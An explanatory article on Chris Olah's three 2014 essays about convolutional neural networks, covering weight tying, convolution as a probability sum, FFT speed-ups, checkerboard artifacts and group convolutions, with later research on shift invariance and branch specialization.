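# Chris Olah's 2014 essays on convolution: modular networks, convolutions and group convolutions

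## What are the three essays, and how does the first explain a convolutional network?

In 2014 Chris Olah published a series of three essays on his blog about convolutional neural networks, the machine learning systems that had recently taken the lead in image recognition. *Conv Nets: A Modular Perspective* came out in July, *Understanding Convolutions* on 13 July and *Groups & Group Convolutions* on 8 December. The first explains a network as built from copies of one reusable part, using almost no mathematics. The second introduces convolution, the operation that gives these networks their name, and the third extends it from shifts to other symmetries, such as rotations. Olah wrote at the start of *Understanding Convolutions* that the series aimed "to bring us to the frontier of convolutional neural networks". He expected the first two essays to be review for anyone who already knew deep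 learning.

Olah later became a leading researcher in interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. He also announced in a later note on the blog that he would write no more deep learning articles there and would co-edit Distill, an online journal of visual and interactive explanations. His home page lists the three essays under "Convolutional Neural Networks", followed by a single Distill article, so the series itself ended at three essays.

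### One module in many places

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, written σ. A common σ replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, a neuron with two inputs, weights −1 and 1, and a bias of 0 outputs 3 for the inputs 2 and 5. For 5 and 4 the total is −1, so it outputs 0. This neuron responds to a rise from the first input to the second. Researchers call the property that a neuron responds to its feature. Neurons at the same depth form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training means adjusting the weights and biases, a little at a time, until the network gets most of its practice examples right.

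Olah's running example is a network that decides whether somebody is speaking in a sound recording. Its inputs are audio samples x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, taken at evenly spaced times. The simplest design is a fully connected layer, in which every neuron takes every sample as an input. Each pairing of sample and neuron has its own weight, so what the layer learns about a rising tone at the start of a recording does not carry over to the same tone at the end.

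Two facts about sound suggest something better. Many useful properties are local: to find out which frequencies are present around some moment, or whether they are going up, a short stretch of samples is enough. And those properties are useful at every moment of the recording, early or late. So one small group of neurons, A, can do the work everywhere. The network applies A to samples 0 and 1, then to samples 1 and 2, and so on to the end:

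yₙ = A(xₙ, xₙ₊₁), with A(x) = σ(Wx + b)

Here x is the window of samples, W holds the weights (one row for each neuron in A), and b holds the biases. With the rise detector from above as A, the samples (2, 2, 5, 4) give (0, 3, 0). Adding another 2 at the front delays the sound by one step, and the output becomes (0, 0, 3, 0). The response shifts with the sound, a property called equivariance that becomes central in the third essay.

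A group of neurons that a network reuses like this is called a module, and forcing the copies to share the same learned numbers is called weight tying. Olah compares this reuse to writing a function once and calling it from many places, which saves typing and leaves fewer places for bugs. He adds in a footnote that weight tying is the more general trick. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, also rely on it.

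A recording of 1,000 samples contains 999 windows of two samples, so a fully connected layer with one output per window needs 999 × 1,000 = 999,000 weights. If each neuron takes only its own two samples but keeps its own weights, the layer needs 1,998. If the weights are also tied, it needs only 2, plus one bias. Locality reduces the number of weights by a factor of 500, and tying reduces it by a further factor of 999. Tying also helps with learning, because each recording provides 999 windows from which to learn the same two weights, while an untied neuron would have only one window per recording.

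A applies the same computation to every window, wherever the window lies in the recording. In Olah's design, a fully connected layer, F, takes all of A's outputs and produces the decision. F has separate weights for each position.

Convolutional layers can be stacked. If a second module B takes pairs of A's outputs, each of B's outputs depends on three samples. Further layers cover longer stretches and build more abstract features from simpler ones. For images, A takes a patch of pixels instead of a window of samples. A two-by-two patch gives A four inputs, and its neurons might detect, in Olah's examples, horizontal edges, vertical edges or contrasts between green and red. The same method works in three dimensions for video and medical scans, though he noted that few people used it. The formulas above are enough, in theory, to program such a network. Olah turns to convolution in the second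 essay because it simplifies the indices and leads to faster implementations.

The module A can have more than one layer of neurons. Olah points to *Network in Network*, a 2013 paper by Lin and colleagues in which A is a small network of several layers. This design set records on several benchmarks. One neuron of the kind above can respond to a rise or to a fall, but not to both. If A contains a rise detector and a fall detector, with a second layer that adds their outputs, it responds to any change. Weight tying works as before, because the network still reuses the same A.

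### Does max-pooling make a network indifferent to small shifts?

Designers at the time usually put a max-pooling layer between convolutional layers. Max-pooling replaces each small block of outputs with its largest value, which keeps the information that a feature was present somewhere in the block but drops its exact position. It also lets later layers cover more of the input. With pooling in blocks of two between A and B, a pair of B's inputs covers five samples instead of three. Olah also says that pooling layers "make us invariant to some very small transformations of the data", meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly.

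With blocks of two, the claim holds for half of the one-step shifts of a single active feature. Shifting (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0) leaves the pooled output at (1, 0), but shifting one step further, to (0, 0, 1, 0), changes it to (0, 1) because the feature crosses the edge of a block. With blocks of size k, a one-step shift changes the pooled output for one in every k starting positions. Richer signals are affected more. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of a steadily rising signal, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which pools to 1, 3, 5 and, after a shift of one, to 2, 4, 6. Every value changes, and the second list is not a shifted copy of the first.

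Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, traced the problem to subsampling by splitting max-pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum over every overlapping window, and the second, subsampling, keeps only every other result. For example, if the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) is treated as a loop, the overlapping maxima are (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1), which shift with the signal. Keeping every other one gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but if the signal shifts by one step, it gives (1, 1, 1, 1). Zhang's remedy, which is standard in signal processing, is to blur the maxima before subsampling. The two results then become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which are closer to each other.

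How much this matters in trained networks was an open question in 2014. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured it on six networks and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. When they cropped the photographs in the usual way and moved the crop one pixel diagonally, a network's top label changed for roughly 5 to 14% of the images, depending on the network. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the figure for one network was close to 30%. People cannot see the difference between the two versions of each picture.

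Azulay and Weiss attached classifiers to the early layers and found that a one-pixel shift changed their predictions less than 5% of the time, but the rate rose towards the later layers. If pooling steadily absorbed small shifts, one would expect the rate to fall with depth. Each round of subsampling increases the number of shifts that don't line up with the sampling grid, until exact invariance holds only for shifts that are multiples of the total subsampling factor.

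Blurring helps, but only partly. For ResNet50, a standard image network, Zhang found that it raised the share of shifted pairs with matching labels by up to 2.1 percentage points and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on small pictures against a black background and could still change the answer about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the nonlinear function σ, which undoes some of the effect of blurring. In their example, a single spike, blurred and subsampled, becomes (0, 4, 4, 0) or (1, 6, 1, 0), depending on where it started. The values sum to 8 in both cases, but a neuron that responds only to values above 5 is active only in the second.

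They also built a fully invariant network, which never subsamples and ends by adding up each feature over the whole image, so a shift only changes the order of the terms in the sum. It was about as accurate as the ordinary version on small images, but it requires too much computation to be practical on large ones. Pooling may not be the main source of stability. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) found that networks adjust their tolerance of small distortions during training, largely by making their filters smoother or rougher. Pooling gives an untrained network more tolerance than image classification requires, and training has to remove some of it.

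Later networks still have this weakness. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop window over a larger photograph, which imitates a slight turn of the camera. A random one-pixel move changed the label for 5.5% of images with ResNet50 and for 2.4% with DINOv2, a much larger and newer model. When they picked the worst one-pixel move for each image, the label changed for about 14% and 7%. The internal description of the image was less stable than the label. For about 40% of images, some one-pixel move changed which other picture ranked as most similar in DINOv2 or another model, OpenCLIP.

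DINOv2 and OpenCLIP are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and have no max-pooling, so pooling cannot be the only cause. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned one such transformer to remove the subsampling errors and make its other operations handle shifts consistently. Agreement between shifted copies rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 81.8%. Their test wraps the image around at the edges, which is easier to handle than a real camera movement. General-purpose chat models had the problem too. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found that GPT-4o changed its answer on 19% of images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 17%, under at least one sideways shift of up to 16 pixels. Newer models have since replaced both.

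The most recent of these results concerns the final layer F in Olah's design. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) took VGG-16, a classic convolutional network, and replaced the fully connected layers at the end with an average of each feature over all positions, followed by one small layer. The average loss of performance under shifts fell from 0.09 to 0.05, and the number of trainable weights and biases fell from 5.2 million to 82,080. The remaining error is periodic and vanishes whenever the shift is a multiple of the block size, as the examples with blocks of two suggest. Olah's sentence about "some very small transformations" is true if "some" is read strictly, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that convolutional networks ignore small shifts in general.

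### AlexNet and its two halves

Olah offers AlexNet as evidence that the approach works. This network, presented by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), sorts photographs into 1,000 classes using five convolutional layers, with pooling in between, and three fully connected layers. Olah gives its accuracy as 63% for the first guess and 85% for the first five guesses together, where random guessing would get 0.1% on the first. The 85% comes from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection. On the same measure, a single network reached about 82%, and the best competing entry, which did not use a neural network, reached about 74%. The later model DINOv2 was right on the first guess for 84% of the images in Shifman and Weiss's sample.

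AlexNet also shows how far weight tying can cut the number of weights in a full-size network. Its first layer has 290,400 neurons, each connected to a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights per neuron. If each neuron had its own weights, the layer would have about 105 million. Instead, the neurons share 96 sets of 363 weights, so the layer has 34,848.

Graphics processors (GPUs) of the time had little memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues spread the network over two of them, connecting the halves only at certain layers. Olah notes that, as a side effect, the first-layer neurons on one GPU came to detect black-and-white edges of various orientations and sizes, while those on the other came to detect colour contrasts and patterns. This happened on every training run, although the weights started out random and nobody had assigned the two halves different features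 to detect. In a footnote, he compares this split to the rods and cones of the retina.

Seven years later he returned to the observation in *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021), a Distill article he co-wrote. A branch here is a part of a network that runs for some layers without access to the parts beside it. The colour split reappeared when the team retrained AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on Places, a collection of scene images, instead of ImageNet.

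The firmest evidence from deeper layers comes from counting neurons in InceptionV1, another image network. Its blocks have four branches each, one of which uses five-by-five patches. In one layer, that branch contains 32 of the 256 neurons, including all 9 that tell colour from black and white. In the next layer, it contains 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 that detect curves and related shapes. Voss and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance below one in 10⁸ for the first layer and one in 10²⁰ for the second. These probabilities would remain small even after correcting for the choice of which families of neurons to count. A more serious worry is that the branch also has larger patches than its neighbours, and curves might need larger patches. The team replies that the two layers contain similar features at the same scale, yet the curve detectors do not gather in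 the first layer's five-by-five branch, nor the colour detectors in the second's. This seems a fair answer, though it rests on two layers of one network. In AlexNet's later layers, the pattern was too faint for the team to be sure of it.

The team suspected that the same division kept appearing because it also exists in ordinary networks, and that splitting a network into branches only makes it visible. To check, they examined the sizes of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They used singular value decomposition, a method that extracts the strongest patterns from a table of numbers. In the strongest pattern, colour neurons and black-and-white neurons in the first layer tended to feed different neurons in the second. The next strongest appeared to separate neurons by frequency, meaning fine or coarse detail. They therefore predicted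 that a network with four branches would divide by frequency as well as colour. They trained a small one, and its branches came out as fine black-and-white, medium and mostly black-and-white, medium colour, and coarse colour. This matched the prediction, though one small model is weak support.

Voss and colleagues offered only an intuition for how a branch comes to specialise. If the early part of a branch happens to detect a few curves, the later part does best by building on curves, which makes it more useful for the early part to detect more of them. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) examined the role of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, more methodically. It also presented branched image-generating networks that separate pictures of animals into components such as fur. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1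 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) re-examined InceptionV1 using a tool that breaks a layer's activity into simpler features than single neurons provide, and found branch specialisation in five of its later layers, again mostly in the five-by-five branch.

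## What is a convolution, and why is a convolutional layer one?

*Understanding Convolutions* begins with a probability problem. Someone drops a ball, and it rolls some distance along a line and stops. They then drop it again from above that spot, perhaps from a different height. How likely is the ball to finish a total distance c from where it started?

Write f(a) for the probability that the first drop carries the ball a distance a, and g(b) for the probability that the second carries it a distance b. Olah leaves both functions general. To put numbers in, suppose the distances are whole numbers from 0 to 3, with f = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and g = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The ball can then reach a total of 3 in four ways:

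| First drop, a | Second drop, b | f(a) × g(b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

Each row multiplies two probabilities because the drops are independent, and the rows add because only one of them can happen. The total is 0.18. The same sum for every total from 0 to 6 gives (0.20, 0.27, 0.23, 0.18, 0.08, 0.03, 0.01), which adds up to 1. This new list is the convolution of f and g, written f ∗ g:

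(f ∗ g)(c) = Σ f(a) g(b), over all pairs with a + b = c

In probability, convolution gives the distribution of the sum of two independent random quantities. Count Bayesie's *Understanding Convolutions in Probability* (2022), a blog post that also explains convolution through probability, describes two ways to organise the calculation. One is to go through the inputs, adding each product f(a)g(b) to the entry for a + b. The other is to fix an output c and add up every product for which a + b = c. Both give the same result, but the first will be useful again at the end of this section.

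Textbooks usually replace b with c − a, which gives the standard form:

(f ∗ g)(c) = Σ f(a) g(c − a), over all a

Olah prefers the version with a + b = c, which he had not seen elsewhere, because it makes the algebra visible. Since a + b = b + a, swapping f and g changes nothing, so convolution is commutative. With a third function h, both (f ∗ g) ∗ h and f ∗ (g ∗ h) sum f(a)g(b)h(c) over all triples with a + b + c = d, so convolution is also associative. The formula only requires that a and b can be combined. If the ball moves in two dimensions, a, b and c become vectors and the formula stays the same. The third essay replaces addition with the composition of symmetries such as rotations, where the order can matter, so convolution may not be commutative.

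### The sliding picture

One advantage of the standard form is that you can draw it. For c = 3, as a runs from 0 to 3, the values of g(c − a) are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which is g written backwards. Placing this reversed copy under f, multiplying each vertical pair and adding the products gives 0.18 again. Sliding the reversed copy along gives the results for other values of c. At c = 6 only one pair still overlaps, and the result falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

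The picture is right, but Olah words it wrongly. He describes g(c − a) as the probability that the ball had been at a, given that it landed at c. In fact it is the probability that a ball dropped at a will land at c. To reason backwards from the landing place, one must also take into account how likely the ball was to be at a in the first place:

P(was at a, given that it landed at c) = f(a) g(c − a) / (f ∗ g)(c)

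For c = 3 and a = 2, the backward probability is 0.06/0.18, or 1/3, while g(1) is 0.3. The gap is wider for a = 3, where the backward probability is about 0.28 and g(0) is 0.5. The two would agree if every intermediate position had been equally likely beforehand. Olah's formula for the convolution is still correct because it uses g(c − a), not the backward probability. If a reader took the words literally and multiplied f(a) by the true backward probability, the result for c = 3 would be about 0.23 instead of 0.18.

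Convolution also works on functions that aren't probabilities. An audio engineer can make an echo by convolving a sound with a function that has two spikes. For example, a spike of 1 followed two steps later by a spike of 0.5 turns the sound (4, 2, 0, 0) into (4, 2, 2, 1), which is the original plus a quieter, delayed copy. In image processing, the small function that slides over the picture is called a kernel. A three-by-three kernel with 1/9 in every cell replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, which blurs the image. A kernel with −1 and 1 in adjacent cells takes the difference between neighbouring pixels, which is roughly zero in smooth areas and large at an edge.

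Whether an edge kernel detects an edge also depends on the edge's direction. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, applies a horizontal pair of weights, 1 and −1, to a white picture with a black vertical band. The output is 1 along one side of the band, −1 along the other and 0 everywhere else. When the picture is turned so the band is horizontal, the output is 0 everywhere.

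### The weight matrix of a convolutional layer

Suppose the module that a convolutional layer repeats is a single neuron with two neighbouring inputs. Its outputs are

yₙ = σ(w₀xₙ + w₁xₙ₊₁ + b)

The formula y = σ(Wx + b) also covers the whole layer at once, if the matrix W has a row for every position. With four inputs and three outputs, W looks like this:

```
w0  w1  0   0
0   w0  w1  0
0   0   w0  w1
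```

The zeros in the matrix represent locality, and the repeated weights along its diagonals represent weight tying. The rise detector has weights w₀ = −1 and w₁ = 1 and a bias of 0. For the inputs (1, 2, 4, 7), the rows compute 2 − 1, 4 − 2 and 7 − 4, so the output is (1, 2, 3).

Multiplying by this matrix is the same as convolving the input with a kernel k that lists the weights in reverse order. In the standard form of convolution, the input at position a contributes to output n with the weight k(n − a). The neuron at position n gives xₙ the weight w₀, so k(0) = w₀. It gives xₙ₊₁ the weight w₁, and n − (n + 1) = −1, so k(−1) = w₁. Read from left to right, the kernel is (w₁, w₀). Olah writes it this way but doesn't explain the reversal. The rise detector has weights (−1, 1), so its kernel is (1, −1). Convolving the inputs (1, 2, 4, 7) with (−1, 1) instead would give (−1, −2, −3), and a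 σ that removes negative values would turn all three into zeros.

Sliding the weights along without reversing them is a separate operation called cross-correlation. Olah's account of image kernels, in which each new pixel is a weighted sum of the pixels under the kernel, strictly speaking describes cross-correlation. Reversing the blur kernel has no effect because it is symmetric, but reversing the edge kernel changes its sign.

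Deep learning software computes cross-correlation too. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library, defines its two-dimensional convolutional layer, *Conv2d*, with the cross-correlation operator. Dive into Deep Learning calls the name "convolutional layer" a misnomer for this reason, but a harmless one, because training finds the weights, and a layer that reversed its kernel would learn the mirror image and produce the same outputs. In the chapter's example of learning a kernel, one version of the program started from random weights, was given only the striped picture and the desired edge map, and reached (1.04, −0.93) after ten steps, close to the intended (1, −1). According to the chapter *Convolutional Networks* in Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, the only reason to reverse the kernel is to make the operation commutative, which helps in proofs but rarely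 in a program. The difference does matter to someone who designs a kernel by hand or copies weights between programs with different conventions.

A smaller inconsistency in the essay is the sign of the bias. Olah writes + b in the formula for a neuron and in the matrix formula, but − b in the equations for the convolutional layer. If the weighted sum is 3 and b = 2, adding b gives 5 and subtracting it gives 1. His footnote calls the bias the "threshold" for the neuron to fire, which fits the minus sign, because the sum then has to exceed b. If training sets b, either sign works as long as it is used consistently, and PyTorch adds the bias.

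### Compact notation and fast routines

At the end of the essay, Olah says that the first benefit of describing networks this way is a compact language for wiring, though he admits that his examples are too simple to show it. The benefit is clearer in a realistic layer. One example in the PyTorch documentation takes 16 stacked images, or channels, of 50 by 100 numbers and produces 33 channels, using three-by-three kernels that move two pixels at a time. As a matrix, the layer would have 38,808 rows and 80,000 columns, or about 3.1 billion entries, but only 4,752 distinct weights. The convolutional description fits on one line: each output channel is a bias plus the sum, over the input channels, of a kernel applied to that channel.

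His second answer is speed. Libraries already had very efficient convolution routines, and running them on graphics processors had been essential to recent progress in computer vision. That was true in 2014, and AlexNet is the obvious example. He added that convolution looks like an O(n²) operation, where the work grows with the square of the input length n, but "rather deep mathematical insights" reduce it to O(n log n). He left the explanation for a future post.

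The n² figure applies when the kernel is about as long as the input. With a kernel of m weights, the direct method takes about n × m multiplications, so the two-weight neuron above needs about 2,000 for a recording of 1,000 samples. For such a layer, the direct method would be faster than the alternative.

### How the Fourier method works

The idea behind the O(n log n) method follows from the condition a + b = c. Use the two lists of probabilities from the dropped ball as the coefficients of polynomials:

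F(z) = 0.4 + 0.3z + 0.2z² + 0.1z³

G(z) = 0.5 + 0.3z + 0.1z² + 0.1z³

When F and G are multiplied out, zᵃ times zᵇ is zᵃ⁺ᵇ, so the coefficient of z³ is the sum of the four products in the table above, 0.18. The coefficients of the product are the convolution f ∗ g. At any particular number z, the value of the product is F(z) × G(z), a single multiplication. At z = −1, both polynomials equal 0.2, so the product is 0.04, which matches the convolution computed earlier: 0.20 − 0.27 + 0.23 − 0.18 + 0.08 − 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. Seven such values determine the seven coefficients, so one can also compute the convolution by evaluating F and G at seven or more points, multiplying the values point by point, and converting the results back into coefficients.

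Evaluating a polynomial of length n at n points, one after another, would take n² steps again. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) avoids this by choosing points in pairs, z and −z. The even powers have the same value at both points, and the odd powers only change sign, so each part needs to be calculated only once per pair. For F at 1 and −1, the even part is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the odd part is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the two values are 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the points are evenly spaced on the unit circle in the complex plane, and their number is a power of two, their squares also form pairs, so the same method works on each half of the polynomial, and then on their halves. There are about log₂ n rounds of halving, with about n steps in each. The conversion back works the same way.

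The values at these points are the Fourier transform of the list, and the convolution theorem says that convolution becomes multiplication after the transform. *Poolformer* (2025), a paper on models for long sequences, proves the theorem in a few lines for circular convolution, in which positions past the end wrap round to the beginning. With only four points, the ball's totals of 4, 5 and 6 would wrap round to 0, 1 and 2, giving the incorrect answer (0.28, 0.30, 0.24, 0.18). Programs prevent this by padding both lists with zeros before transforming them.

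Convolving two lists of 1,000 numbers directly takes a million multiplications. The fast Fourier method uses three transforms of padded length 2,048, which together take roughly 68,000 steps, ignoring constant factors.

### When software uses it

The FFT was a serious option for image networks when Olah wrote the essays. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues, December 2014) presented two FFT implementations from Facebook that ran faster on many layers than cuDNN, the convolution library from the chip maker NVIDIA. Kernels of three by three pixels later became the usual choice, and the FFT is rarely worth using for kernels that small. Libraries now offer several methods. According to NVIDIA, cuDNN can treat a convolution as a matrix multiplication, or use either the FFT or the Winograd transform, a different shortcut that suits small kernels. The scientific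 computing library SciPy has a function, *choose_conv_method*, that estimates which method will be fastest for the given inputs.

Very long kernels have since appeared in models that process sequences such as DNA. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design behind Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion adjustable numbers. It mixes kernels of 7 weights, of 128 weights and of the full length of the sequence, along with a few attention layers, which compare every position with every other. Only the full-length kernels use the FFT. For the others, the team cuts the weight matrix into square blocks. With a sequence of six, a kernel of four and blocks of three by three, the matrix has one block that appears twice, another that appears once, and a block of zeros that the program can skip. Graphics processors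 have special hardware for multiplying such blocks, while FFT methods use the chip less efficiently.

In smaller versions of the model, Ku and colleagues were also able to shorten most of the long kernels with almost no loss. When they replaced two out of every three full-length kernels with seven-weight ones, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.87 to 2.88. A mixture of all three lengths did best, at 2.83.

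The situation was similar in July 2026. The software in *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) uses the FFT for kernels that span the whole input and direct routines for kernels of up to 128 weights. The main alternative to the FFT-based layer is attention, which also takes n² steps. On the hardware tested, the layer became faster than attention only when inputs reached a length of about 16,000. For shorter inputs, the time spent moving data to and from memory cancels the theoretical saving, and zero padding and complex numbers add to that time. For longer inputs the saving is large, and the team trained a genome model on stretches of up to 16 million letters.

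Memory can be the tighter limit on small devices. In *Enabling Long FFT Convolutions on Memory-Constrained FPGAs via Chunking*, Wang, Gupta and Prasanna (2026) convolved a sequence of 450,000 numbers with a kernel of the same length on a reprogrammable chip, using 2.8 megabytes of on-chip memory. A direct calculation would need more than 100 billion multiplications. They split the work into chunks and added the overlapping results, which reduced throughput by 7% for the longest sequences. Olah was right about the speed-up, but it benefits a kind of network that hardly existed when he wrote and does little for the small kernels in his examples.

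### Running the matrix backwards

The weight matrix also explains a flaw in images generated by neural networks. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Olah and two colleagues at Google Brain noticed that many of these images had a faint checkerboard pattern when seen up close (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016). Image generators of the time usually started from a small, coarse picture and enlarged it step by step, using a layer called a deconvolution or transposed convolution. This layer uses the matrix of an ordinary convolution with its rows and columns exchanged, so each input value adds a weighted copy of the kernel to the output. Adding up weighted copies is the first of Count Bayesie's two ways of organising the sum.

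Take a kernel of three weights and a stride of 2, meaning that the kernel moves two positions at a time. The ordinary matrix, from seven inputs to three outputs, is

```
w0  w1  w2  0   0   0   0
0   0   w0  w1  w2  0   0
0   0   0   0   w0  w1  w2
```

When the layer is run backwards, it turns three values into seven, and each column of the matrix holds the weights that contribute to one of the seven outputs. The columns contain 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1 weights, so away from the ends, the outputs alternate between one contribution and two. If all the weights and inputs equal 1, the output is the striped pattern (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1). In two dimensions, the patterns along the two axes multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others, and the stripes become a checkerboard.

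Training could in principle remove the stripes. Here, a uniform input gives a uniform interior if w₀ + w₂ = w₁, as with the weights (0.5, 1, 0.5). But that restricts what the layer can express, and Odena and colleagues report that it is hard to achieve in real networks, where many channels must be balanced at once. If the stride divides the kernel size, as with a kernel of size 4 and a stride of 2, every interior output gets the same number of contributions. This made the patterns milder but did not remove them, because the network could still learn weights that produced them.

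Their remedy was to enlarge the picture first, by repeating each pixel, and then apply an ordinary convolution with a stride of 1. A uniform input then gives a uniform output away from the borders, whatever the weights are. The checkerboards vanished when they made this change in image generators and in a network that repaints photographs in the style of a painting. The evidence is sample images, without measured scores, but one comparison is hard to dismiss. Networks with deconvolution showed the pattern even before training, when their weights were random, while networks with the new layers didn't show it before or after training.

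The same unevenness can affect networks that only recognise images. Training runs the matrix of every convolutional layer backwards to work out how a change in each input would affect the error. If the stride does not divide the kernel size, some pixels can receive a much larger signal than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the picture. Odena and colleagues suggested that this might make networks easier to fool with tiny changes to those pixels, but did not investigate it.

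## How does convolution extend from shifts to other symmetries?

Olah opens *Groups & Group Convolutions* by asking how symmetric a square is. To answer, he names the moves that leave the square covering the same space as before. One is a clockwise quarter turn, r. Another is a horizontal flip, s, which swaps the left and right sides. A plain square looks the same after each move, so Olah draws an "F" on it to show its orientation. Numbered corners do the same job:

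```
start     r       s       rs      sr
1 2      4 1     2 1     3 2     1 4
4 3      3 2     3 4     4 1     2 3
```

Products are read from right to left, so rs means flip, then turn, and sr means turn, then flip. The results differ, since rs leaves corners 2 and 4 in place, while sr leaves corners 1 and 3 in place.

Combining r and s gives eight symmetries: e (do nothing), r, r², r³, s, rs, r²s and r³s. Longer sequences always reduce to one of these. Olah's example is rsr = s, meaning that a turn, a flip and another turn have the same effect as the flip alone. Undoing the last turn on both sides gives sr = r³s.

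Olah draws the eight symmetries as points, with blue arrows for r and red arrows for s. Every point has one arrow of each colour leaving it and one arriving, and the graph looks the same from every point. For example, following red, blue, red and blue arrows from any point brings you back to it. The graph would be the same if r were an anticlockwise turn, or if the moves acted on something other than a square. Mathematicians call this abstract pattern a group. Olah credits Nathan Carter's book *Visual Group Theory* with the idea of building the subject on these graphs, which are known as Cayley diagrams.

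The usual definition comes in an optional part of the essay. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into another element of the set, and it must meet three conditions:

- **Identity:** some element e satisfies ex = xe = x for every x. Doing nothing counts as a move.
- **Inverses:** every x has an x⁻¹ with xx⁻¹ = x⁻¹x = e. You can undo any move. For the square, r³ undoes r, and s undoes itself.
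- **Associativity:** (ab)c = a(bc). Only the order of the moves matters, and the brackets make no difference.

On the graph, the identity is the starting point, inverses let you follow arrows backwards, and associativity corresponds to the graph looking the same from every point. Olah proves the claim about associativity in a footnote, where he reads products from left to right instead of right to left as in the main text.

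### From shuffled cards to group convolution

The next group consists of the ways to rearrange three cards. Olah writes (12) for swapping the first two cards and (23) for swapping the last two. Together they generate all six rearrangements. A shuffle picks a rearrangement at random, so it is a probability distribution over the group, and shuffling twice resembles dropping the ball twice. If the first shuffle gives a with probability f(a) and the second gives b with probability g(b), the combined rearrangement is ba. Adding up the pairs that lead to the same result gives

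(g ∗ f)(c) = Σ g(b) f(a), over all pairs with ba = c

Olah puts the second shuffle on the left to match the right-to-left order of products. Exchanging the letters gives the more familiar form:

(f ∗ g)(c) = Σ f(a) g(b), over all pairs with ab = c

(f ∗ g)(c) = Σ f(a) g(a⁻¹c), over all a

The second line follows because ab = c means b = a⁻¹c. If the group is the integers under addition, ab becomes a + b and a⁻¹c becomes c − a, so ordinary convolution is a special case. (The "grouped convolution" of deep learning software is a different thing: it splits a layer's channels into separate sets, as AlexNet's two halves did.)

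Olah's sample shuffle applies (12) 40% of the time and (23) 60% of the time. After two rounds, the cards are back in their original order with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The other possible results are the two cyclic rearrangements, in which every card moves along one place and the end card goes round to the other end, each with probability 0.24. Repeating this shuffle never makes all six orders equally likely, although Olah says that repeated shuffles generally bring the distribution closer to uniform. Every round makes exactly one swap, so only these three orders are possible after an even number of rounds, and only the other three after an odd number. The probability of each possible order therefore approaches 1/3. Adding a small chance of leaving the cards alone in each round would make the probabilities of all six orders approach 1/6.

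The square shows what happens to the algebra. Let f be r or nothing and g be s or nothing, each with probability 1/2:

| Convolution | Results, each with probability 1/4 |
|---|---|
| f ∗ g | e, r, s, rs |
| g ∗ f | e, r, s, sr = r³s |

Group convolution is therefore not commutative in general. It is still associative, for the same reason as ordinary convolution, with abc = d in place of a + b + c = d.

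Olah notes that convolution often inherits the algebraic properties of the underlying operation. If the operation is commutative, so is convolution. If the operation has an identity e, convolution has one too, the function that is 1 at e and 0 elsewhere. However, convolution does not inherit inverses. In the example, g ∗ g = g, since a second fifty-fifty flip changes nothing after the first. If g had an inverse, convolving both sides with it would make g the identity, which it is not.

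The sum over pairs with ab = c uses no inverses, so it also makes sense for structures weaker than groups. Olah suggests monoids and categories. Monoids don't require inverses, so they suit processes where you "can't go backwards". In categories, only some pairs of elements combine, and Olah thinks they could describe machines that move at random between states. "As far as I can tell, no one's really considered these," he writes, though he adds in a footnote that algebraists already construct such convolutions implicitly.

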